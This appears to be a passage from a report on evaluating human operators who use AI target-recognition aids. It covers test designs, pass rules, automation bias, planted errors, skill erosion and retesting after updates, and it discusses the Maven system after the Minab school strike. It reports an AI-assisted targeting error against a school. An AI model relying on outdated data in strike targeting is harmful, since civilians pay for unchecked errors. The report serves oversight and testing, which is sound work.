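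Having operators judge each image once is nearly as precise as having them judge it twice, with and without the aid, and takes half the time. Half of the operators see images 1 to 50 with the aid and 51 to 100 without it, and the others do the reverse. Operators don't have to come back a month later, because they never see the same image twice. This is usually the best choice for a unit that can spare its people for one day.

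Testers can also use the judge-advise-judge design, in which operators see the aid's answer only after giving their own. The FDA accepts this order for software that doctors consult only after their own reading, but notes that doctors may try less hard on the first reading because they know help is coming. Its remedy is to withhold help on some randomly chosen images and to tell doctors which ones only after they have answered. Testers of targeting aids could do the same at almost no cost.

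An average gain can still hide harm to some operators. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes a standard model that separates the two:

score = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is a fixed overall level, τᵢ is the effect of working with or without the aid, and Rⱼ is the general skill of operator j. The term (τR)ᵢⱼ is how much more or less than average that operator gains from the aid, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining error. If (τR) varies a lot, an average gain of five points could come from some operators gaining fifteen and others losing five, and the unit would need to know which operators gain and which lose.

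### Step 5: Add wrong advice and load

Deliberately planting wrong labels conflicts with the FDA's advice not to choose cases by the software's performance. Testers can resolve this conflict by keeping two sets of results. They can use images with the aid's natural output to measure how much it helps, and images with planted errors to measure how operators respond when it fails.

Testers can then combine the accuracy rates for right and wrong advice, weighting each by how often that kind of advice occurs. Suppose operators are right on 92 percent of images with right advice and 60 percent of images with wrong advice. In a test where 20 percent of the advice is wrong, they score about 86 percent. If the aid is wrong on 5 percent of objects in service, they would score about 90 percent there. The service figure is approximate because operators can become more careful when they meet more errors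 than usual, as they do in the test.

Testers can best study stressors such as fatigue or a faster queue by running extra sessions with the same operators, in an order that varies between people. A tester who can run only one extra session should choose the stressor that the unit is most likely to face.

Small differences in how testers run the sessions can spoil the results. Parker and colleagues describe a 1970s Air Force programme, "Have Cracks, Will Travel", that took the same cracked parts from base to base and used recorded briefings with slides so that every inspector heard the same instructions. They also recommend a practice set, a different random order for each inspector, specimen labels that reveal nothing about the cracks, and an independent monitor at each site. They warn that inspectors without a time limit may spend longer on each part than they would at work. Tests of target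 recognition should likewise give operators only as much time as the mission allows.

### Step 6: Choose the measures

The main measures are hits and false alarms, which are used to calculate sensitivity and criterion, and the shares of wrong advice that operators accept and of right advice that they reject. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, recommends collecting a yes-or-no decision first and a finer rating second. An operator would first choose "target" or "not target", then rate their confidence. The decision comes first because it leads to action, and a hit rate that analysts later derive from the ratings may not match what the operator would have done. Testers should also log response times and missing answers.

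Programmes often want to add questionnaires on trust, workload and situation awareness. These can help explain poor test performance, but good ratings can't make up for it. Petrick and colleagues make the same distinction in medicine, where a survey of whether doctors like a feature may have little to do with how well they diagnose with it.

In a widely used trust questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), people rate how far they agree with 12 statements about an automated system on a seven-point scale. A high total isn't necessarily good. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) want to know whether soldiers' trust is well calibrated, which a single total can't show. Suppose an aid is right 95 percent of the time in the open and 60 percent under trees. An operator who rates it 5 out of 7 in both places has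 the same average as one who rates it 7 and 3, but only the second has noticed the difference. Testers should ask about each condition separately. Better still, they can ask operators to predict how many of the next 20 labels will be right, and compare the prediction with the result.

The NASA Task Load Index measures workload by having operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. People use the scales differently, so each operator's ratings are most useful when compared with the same operator's ratings without the aid. Testers should collect the ratings right after each session, before memories fade. A drop in workload is an improvement only if the operator still catches wrong advice, because an operator who has stopped checking labels will also report a lower workload.

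Testers can measure **situation awareness** by freezing a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanking the screens and asking questions with known answers, a method Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. In a simulation of the *Vincennes* incident, for example, asking whether the aircraft was climbing would show which crew members knew. The pauses interrupt the task, and operators may start to watch for whatever the last question covered. Testers can reduce these problems by varying the questions and keeping the pauses out of the sessions that produce the main score. They can avoid interruptions by using rating scales such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, in which operators rate how aware they felt, but operators can't report what they failed to notice.

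ARLIS warns against measuring what is easy instead of what matters, and lists trust and usability among the qualities that testers neglect. This criticism is fair for tests that report only an algorithm's speed and precision. In a test of operators, though, trust and usability are the easy qualities to measure, because testers can use a questionnaire.

### Step 7: Set the pass rule

Testers should set the pass rule before anyone sees the data, as the FDA recommends for success criteria. The choice of rule can decide the outcome. The table applies four possible rules to the 12 operators who averaged 85 percent, assuming that each also faced ten wrong labels and that together they caught 75 percent of them.

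| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 80% | 85% | Pass |
| The lower 95% confidence bound on the average is at least 80% | 79.98% | Fail, just |
| At least 90% of operators score above 75% | About 89% | Fail, just |
| Operators catch at least 70% of wrong advice | 75%, with a lower bound of about 66% | Pass on the estimate, fail on the bound |

A rule based on the average is simple and suits a comparison between two aids. But with a standard deviation of 0.08 between operators, the average passes comfortably even though about one in four operators falls below the 80 percent requirement and about one in ten falls below 75 percent.

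Using the confidence bound reduces the chance that a programme passes by luck. It also gives programmes a reason to test enough people, because 24 operators with the same average would have a lower bound of about 81 percent and pass. But the bound still applies only to the average, so a programme could pass with a very large test even if many operators did badly.

A floor for individual operators makes most sense where each person works alone, such as a gunner with an aided sight. A good average is little comfort to the people in front of the weakest gunner. NASA's rule for inspectors works this way. Analysts find the crack size that each inspector can reliably detect, then add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average:

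standard size = average + k × standard deviation

With k at about 1.3 for ten or so inspectors, the result is a size that 90 percent of inspectors should be able to detect. Prosser (2023) presents the same rule with a check on false calls. If an inspector's false-call rate exceeds 1 percent, the team investigates the cause before that inspector can be included in the average. For targets, the rule subtracts k standard deviations from the average instead of adding them, because targets are easier to identify at shorter range. If operators can reliably identify tanks out to 2.0 km on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 km, the figure to publish is about 1.5 km.

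NASA had good reason to define its rule carefully. The standard crack sizes it had used since the 1970s were supposed to cover 95 percent of inspectors. Parker and colleagues report that a later analysis found they covered half or fewer in many cases. The original study had tested 420 cracks but only five to seven inspectors per method.

Small samples limit what testers can claim about a performance floor. Even if all 12 operators cleared it, testers could be 95 percent confident only that at least 78 percent of all such operators would. To show this for 90 percent of operators, testers would need 29 people, all of them passing. NASA accepts 50 percent confidence for the share of inspectors, but each inspector's own figure already includes a 95 percent margin, which makes the standard stricter.

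None of the first three rules can detect over-reliance. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time, operators who accept all its advice will each score 95 percent and pass all three. A rule on how operators handle wrong advice is therefore essential for any aid that names targets or recommends strikes. Because operators could pass that rule by rejecting everything, the test also needs a limit on how much right advice they reject.

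A rule that allows no errors may be too harsh. Inspectors can demonstrate 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence by finding 29 cracks out of 29. If the same rule were applied to wrong labels, a crew that catches 95 percent of them would fail more than three times in four. Combining rules also makes a good system more likely to fail. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing each of three independent rules, it has only a 73 percent chance of passing all three. Testers can raise a good system's chance of passing by testing more operators. They should calculate that chance in advance so that a programme doesn't respond to an unlucky failure by lowering the standard.

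The comparison with the unaided baseline needs its own rule. The rule could require the lower bound of the gain to be above zero. If the aid's purpose is speed, the rule could instead allow a small loss of accuracy, say two points, that the command has agreed to accept.

### Step 8: Analyse the results

Analysts arrange the results in a grid with a row for each operator and a column for each image. Row averages differ partly because of skill and partly by chance, so analysts have to subtract the chance part. In the example, the operators' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.085, or a variance of 0.0073. Subtracting the chance part, 0.0887/100, leaves an operator variance of 0.0064. With only 20 images, the standard deviation of the averages would rise to about 0.104, and a tester who skipped the subtraction would think the operators differed in skill much more than they do.

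For the same reason, testers should be slow to judge an individual operator. One operator's score on 100 images has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 74 percent doesn't prove that the operator's true accuracy is below a 75 percent minimum.

Petrick and colleagues list several methods that account for both readers and cases, along with free software that lets people without statistical training use them. Not all of these methods suit yes-or-no answers, but some have been validated for them. *Package {MRMCbinary}*, by Lee and Lee, provides software written specifically for such answers. A simple alternative is to resample the data, drawing operators and images at random with replacement thousands of times and recording how much the result varies. With only a dozen operators, all these intervals are approximate, so a cautious analyst will treat a result as close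 as 79.98 against 80 as undecided, regardless of the rule.

Analysts should calculate hits and false alarms separately, and compute sensitivity for each operator before averaging. Pooling everyone's answers first can give a figure that doesn't describe any single operator. The inspection handbook shows this with data from four engine disks, whose combined detection curve doesn't match the curve for any individual disk.

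The plan should also specify in advance which comparison is the main one, how to handle missing answers and when to exclude a session. If equipment fails during an inspection test, the handbook requires inspectors to repeat the whole affected part. Otherwise testers could be tempted to keep only the portion that went well.

### Step 9: Report

The inspection handbook calls for four kinds of record: a description of the system, the design of the test, every individual result, and a summary. For an aided target recognition test, the system description should include the software version and threshold, the display, and what operators knew about the aid. The individual results should list each operator's score so that readers can see the spread, and identify operators by code number to keep the scores out of their personnel files.

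A commander needs a summary in plain terms. For the example, it could read: "Operators like these identify about 85 of 100 targets, and the true average is probably between 79 and 91. About one operator in ten identifies fewer than 75. When the aid is wrong, they accept its answer about one time in four." The summary should also give the false-alarm rate, the share of targets expected in service, and the conditions that the test left out.

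### When operators are scarce

Programme managers will object, with some justification, that trained operators are too few and too busy. Parker and colleagues can recommend more inspectors because extra inspectors cost little compared with making and measuring cracked parts. In a targeting test the reverse is often true, because adding a recorded image costs little but adding a qualified operator may mean taking one from a deployed unit. The Army's drone-operator experiment and the Navy's sonar experiment both ran into this problem.

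Adding images can't fully make up for having too few operators. With the variances used here, a test with six operators has a standard error of at least 0.033, however many images they judge. A programme that can recruit only six operators should report that uncertainty, even if it collects thousands of answers.

If a unit has exactly 12 operators and all of them take the test, differences between them no longer add uncertainty about the unit's average, and the standard error falls from 0.031 to 0.020. NASA has a similar option, called special evaluation, in which every inspector who will work on a part has to pass. The result then applies only to the people tested, so each replacement has to take the test too.

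The test also need only take about one long working day per operator. A set of 100 targets and 300 non-targets, at 30 seconds each, takes three hours and 20 minutes if everyone judges each image once. An hour of practice and a second session of the same length, for wrong advice and load, bring the total to seven hours and 40 minutes, or roughly 185 hours for 24 operators. Trainees can try out the instructions and images first, so that qualified people don't spend their day finding faults in the test. Afterwards, testers can show operators which vehicles they got wrong, which gives the unit some recognition training in return, but those images then have to be retired from future tests.

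## Keeping test results valid after the system is fielded

A passing test result applies to one version of a recognition aid, used by certain operators on certain targets, and all three change once a unit has the system.

The software often changes first. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, who would rather license software than own it because "we can just iterate inside of that license period". That brings improvements quickly, but operators in June may be using a different version from the one tested in January. The aid's data sources change too. Maven drew on 179 of them at US Central Command in 2024, and CSIS has heard from industry that the number has since risen significantly.

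Targets change too, sometimes without anyone updating the records. The school in Minab had once been part of the military base next door. A fence went up to separate them between 2013 and 2016, according to a New York Times report relayed by Defense One (2026), and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed it. A tester who had used the military's database as the answer key would have marked "military site" as the correct label for the school. Testers therefore have to recheck the answer key as well as the images.

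A system's operators change after it is tested. The number of Maven users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, so about half of the September users had less than nine months' experience with it. Even without such growth, if a third of a force's operators leave each year, fewer than half of the operators the test sampled from will remain after two years. Those who stay may have learned shortcuts or lost some of their skill at recognizing targets without the AI.

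| What changes | Sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The aid | The new version gives different answers on a stored set of images | Apply the update rule given below |
| Targets and terrain | New vehicles or sites appear, or operators overrule the aid more often in one area | Collect recent images, check the answers afresh, and test operators on them |
| Operators' habits | Decisions get faster and operators overrule fewer labels, though the aid hasn't improved | Test with seeded errors, then retrain if operators miss them |
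| Unaided skill | Scores without the aid fall while scores with it hold steady | Schedule more unaided practice |
| The people | A large share of operators, say a third, joined after the test | Qualify the newcomers and test a new sample |

### Qualifying operators

Operators need to pass a certification test before they use a targeting aid unsupervised. A sensible start would be the entrance test that the Army's sensor laboratory gave its soldiers, which had a pass mark of 95 percent on clear images. Certification should also test operators on poor images without the aid, and in a session with the aid in which some labels are wrong.

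The session needs enough wrong labels to separate good operators from careless ones. If it has 20 and operators must catch at least 17 to pass, an operator who catches 95 percent of errors in the long run will pass 98 percent of the time, but one who catches only 75 percent will pass 23 percent of the time. With 40 wrong labels and a pass mark of 35, the careless operator will pass only 4 percent of the time, and the good operator about 99 percent. The session also needs a limit on how many correct labels an operator can reject. The certificate should name the version of the aid.

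Maven's users may get much less preparation than this. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, contrasts Maven with earlier automated weapons, whose operators spent weeks learning how the weapons fail before operating them. It adds that no formal doctrine covers how AI fails. This account is second-hand, and the Army began adding Maven to its training in March 2026.

### Practice with an aid that fails

Warning people that an aid can fail does little to prepare them for a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, half of the students also experienced two faults for which no alarm sounded, while the aid worked perfectly for the rest. All the students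 then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and, at the end, gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

Each percentage is based on only about ten people, but the first difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The students who had only heard the warning improved as soon as they experienced a real failure. In service, however, that first failure could result in a missed target.

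Practice with missed alarms didn't help students catch the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which people who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but paid no more attention when the aid gave no alarm. Operators of a targeting aid therefore need practice with both unmarked targets and wrong labels.

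Later work by the same group supports practice with failures. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used an aid before it failed and whether this was its first or second failure. They found that failures influenced people more than length of use did.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI, then 40 more, of which 12 had wrong suggestions. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 and 46 percent correctly. All the radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much that start affected the results. But even the most experienced did much worse when the suggestion was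 wrong, which is a good reason not to excuse senior operators from certification.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In the spacecraft experiment, practice reduced one kind of error without eliminating it and did not change the other, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. A unit that adds failures to its training still has to measure whether operators improve.

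Training could also go too far and teach operators to reject every label, so practice sets should include many correct ones, and instructors should score how operators respond to them.

### Whether aids erode unaided skill

The recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine and education. The medical case is the closer match, because the software marks suspected growths on a colonoscopy screen much as a targeting aid marks vehicles. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists before and after their clinics began to use such software routinely. Before the change, the endoscopists found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without the software.

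*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists serious objections to the study. The patients differed before and after, the study covered only 19 endoscopists and did not report how long they spent looking, and the number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly. But *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with the software later did better. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but beginners may well learn from an aid that shows them what they overlooked.

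Experiments on school-type tasks mostly find a short-term loss in unaided performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people with AI help solved more of the first 12 problems than a control group without it. When the researchers removed the help for the last three, the AI group solved fewer problems and skipped more. More people may have dropped out of the control group, which could have exaggerated this gap, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address the problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though weaker solvers may have asked for help more often.

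These drops may not last, and some studies find none. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that detected no later loss. It also cites a 2025 experiment in high-school mathematics, in which unrestricted AI help lowered students' later unaided scores but a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. An operator who sees the label first on every vehicle is probably more like the students who had unrestricted help.

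The evidence justifies measuring unaided skill, but it is too weak to predict how fast operators lose it. A unit could start with a test session every three months and lengthen the interval if scores hold. With 50 targets per session and a hit rate of about 85 percent, a drop of less than 20 percentage points in one operator's score could not be reliably distinguished from chance. In the average score of a group of 24, a drop of about 4 points would be detectable if the image sets are equally hard and everyone declines by a similar amount.

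Operators could also practise identifying targets unaided during ordinary work. For one object in twenty, chosen at random, the software could withhold its label until the operator has identified the object. This would provide an ongoing baseline of how well operators identify current targets without help, but units should switch the feature off when a delay would be dangerous.

### Planting artificial targets during service

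Airport screening offers a model for checking people's performance while they work. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. If not, it displays a message that the screener missed it. Supervisors get a hit rate for each kind of threat without taking anyone off the job, and screeners get feedback they would almost never get from real threats.

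Supervisors also have to count the harmless bags that screeners stop. Inserted pictures may look pasted in, and screeners can learn to recognise them. Inserting pictures also makes threats somewhat more common, which should make screeners more alert. But if the software adds one picture for every fifty bags, threats are still rare, and the experiments on rare targets give no reason to expect that the increase would stop screeners from missing them.

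*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar exercise, in which an organisation plants mistakes in AI advice to see whether people recognise them. The paper uses healthcare as its example and argues that such drills should become standard practice. Because it is a proposal, it can't show how well the drills would work with targeting aids.

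A planted image of a gun in baggage screening delays a suitcase, but a planted image of a tank could end up on a list of targets to strike. Planted images for a targeting aid should therefore go in a queue of recorded video that looks like live work but has no connection to weapons. Hiding the aid's box around a real target during operations would be indefensible, because the operator might miss the target.

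If an operator accepts a quarter of wrong labels, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 72 planted errors, or 36 weeks at two a week. Twenty-four operators would together see 72 in under two weeks at the same pace, but their pooled rate would be less precise than that because each operator has lasting habits.

### What logs can show

The aid should record its version, its label and score, the operator's decision and the time taken for every object. Software can collect all this cheaply, which makes it tempting to use the rate of agreement between operator and aid as a measure of success. But agreement can rise for opposite reasons. Here is an illustration with target-or-not decisions:

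| | At the original test | Later, with a better aid | Later, with less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| Right labels the operator rejects | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong labels the operator overrules | 70% | 70% | 32% |
| Operator agrees with the aid | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Pair is right | 94% | 96% | 91% |

Only the last row distinguishes the two later cases, and computing it requires the correct answers. Supervisors can get some of these answers by sampling past decisions each month, including objects the aid did not box, and asking experts to judge them from better images without seeing the aid's label.

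Decision times can give an earlier warning. In the experiment with toy-brick objects, students took almost four times as long to overrule a faulty arrow as to follow it, so a log with hardly any long decisions is worth checking. It also helps to record which evidence the operator opened, but this doesn't prove that the operator took it in. In the spacecraft experiment, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up everything they needed to disprove it.

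### When an update needs a new operator test

The Pentagon's manual leaves programme managers to decide what triggers retesting. They can start with a check that needs no operators, running the new version on a sealed set of images and comparing its answers with those of the last version that passed a full operator test. Comparing it only with the previous version would let small changes add up. If ten updates each raised the false-alarm rate by half a percentage point, the drone aid described earlier would go from 49 false flags to 98 without any single update looking important.

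The comparison has to cover individual errors as well as totals. Suppose the old and new versions are each wrong on 100 of the same 2,000 images, but they have only 40 of those errors in common. Accuracy hasn't changed, but operators have had no chance to learn 60 of the new version's errors.

| What the update changes | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Nothing the operator sees, and every answer on the sealed set is the same | A record of the new version |
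| Some answers, but hit and false-alarm rates stay within the tested range, the kinds of error are familiar, and the display and task are the same | A small check with about 12 operators |
| Error rates outside the tested range, a new kind of error, a new sensor or mission, new labels, explanations or recommendations, or a different way to mark, accept or reject objects | A full operator test |

The last row includes the effort of rejecting a label because seemingly minor changes in that effort can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting took extra work. A short form that operators must fill in whenever they overrule the aid could therefore lead them to correct fewer of its mistakes, even if the developer thinks of the form as record-keeping.

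In the small check, each operator could judge 20 wrong labels mixed with many right ones. If operators accepted 25 percent of wrong labels in the full test, a check of this size would reliably detect a rise only if the rate reached about 40 percent. The check can therefore catch a bad update, but passing it doesn't show that the update made no difference. A poor or doubtful result should lead to the full test. Repeating the check after a month also makes sense, because operators need time to form habits with the new version.

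Some updates can't wait for testing to finish, such as when the enemy starts using a new vehicle. In the meantime, a unit could use the new version with a second person judging each target from the unlabelled image.

### The changes to Maven after Minab

After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting, summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike. Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets itself.

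These changes address the data, the software and the procedures, but the published account mentions no test of whether analysts now catch outdated files more often. The changes probably help, since a warning gives an analyst a reason to look again. But the rule above would require a full operator test, because the warning is a new kind of advice that analysts can trust too much or too little.

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 planned targets have changed use, and that the software flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. The software would raise about 54 flags, of which only 4 or 5 would be correct. Analysts might start to dismiss the flags, or to trust a file because it has no flag. Testers could measure both tendencies by planting outdated files, some with a flag and some without.

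Maven also can't correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. An analyst who notices that a barracks has become a school has to get someone else to change the record, or the next analyst will face the same error. A test could measure how long the correction takes to reach the database.
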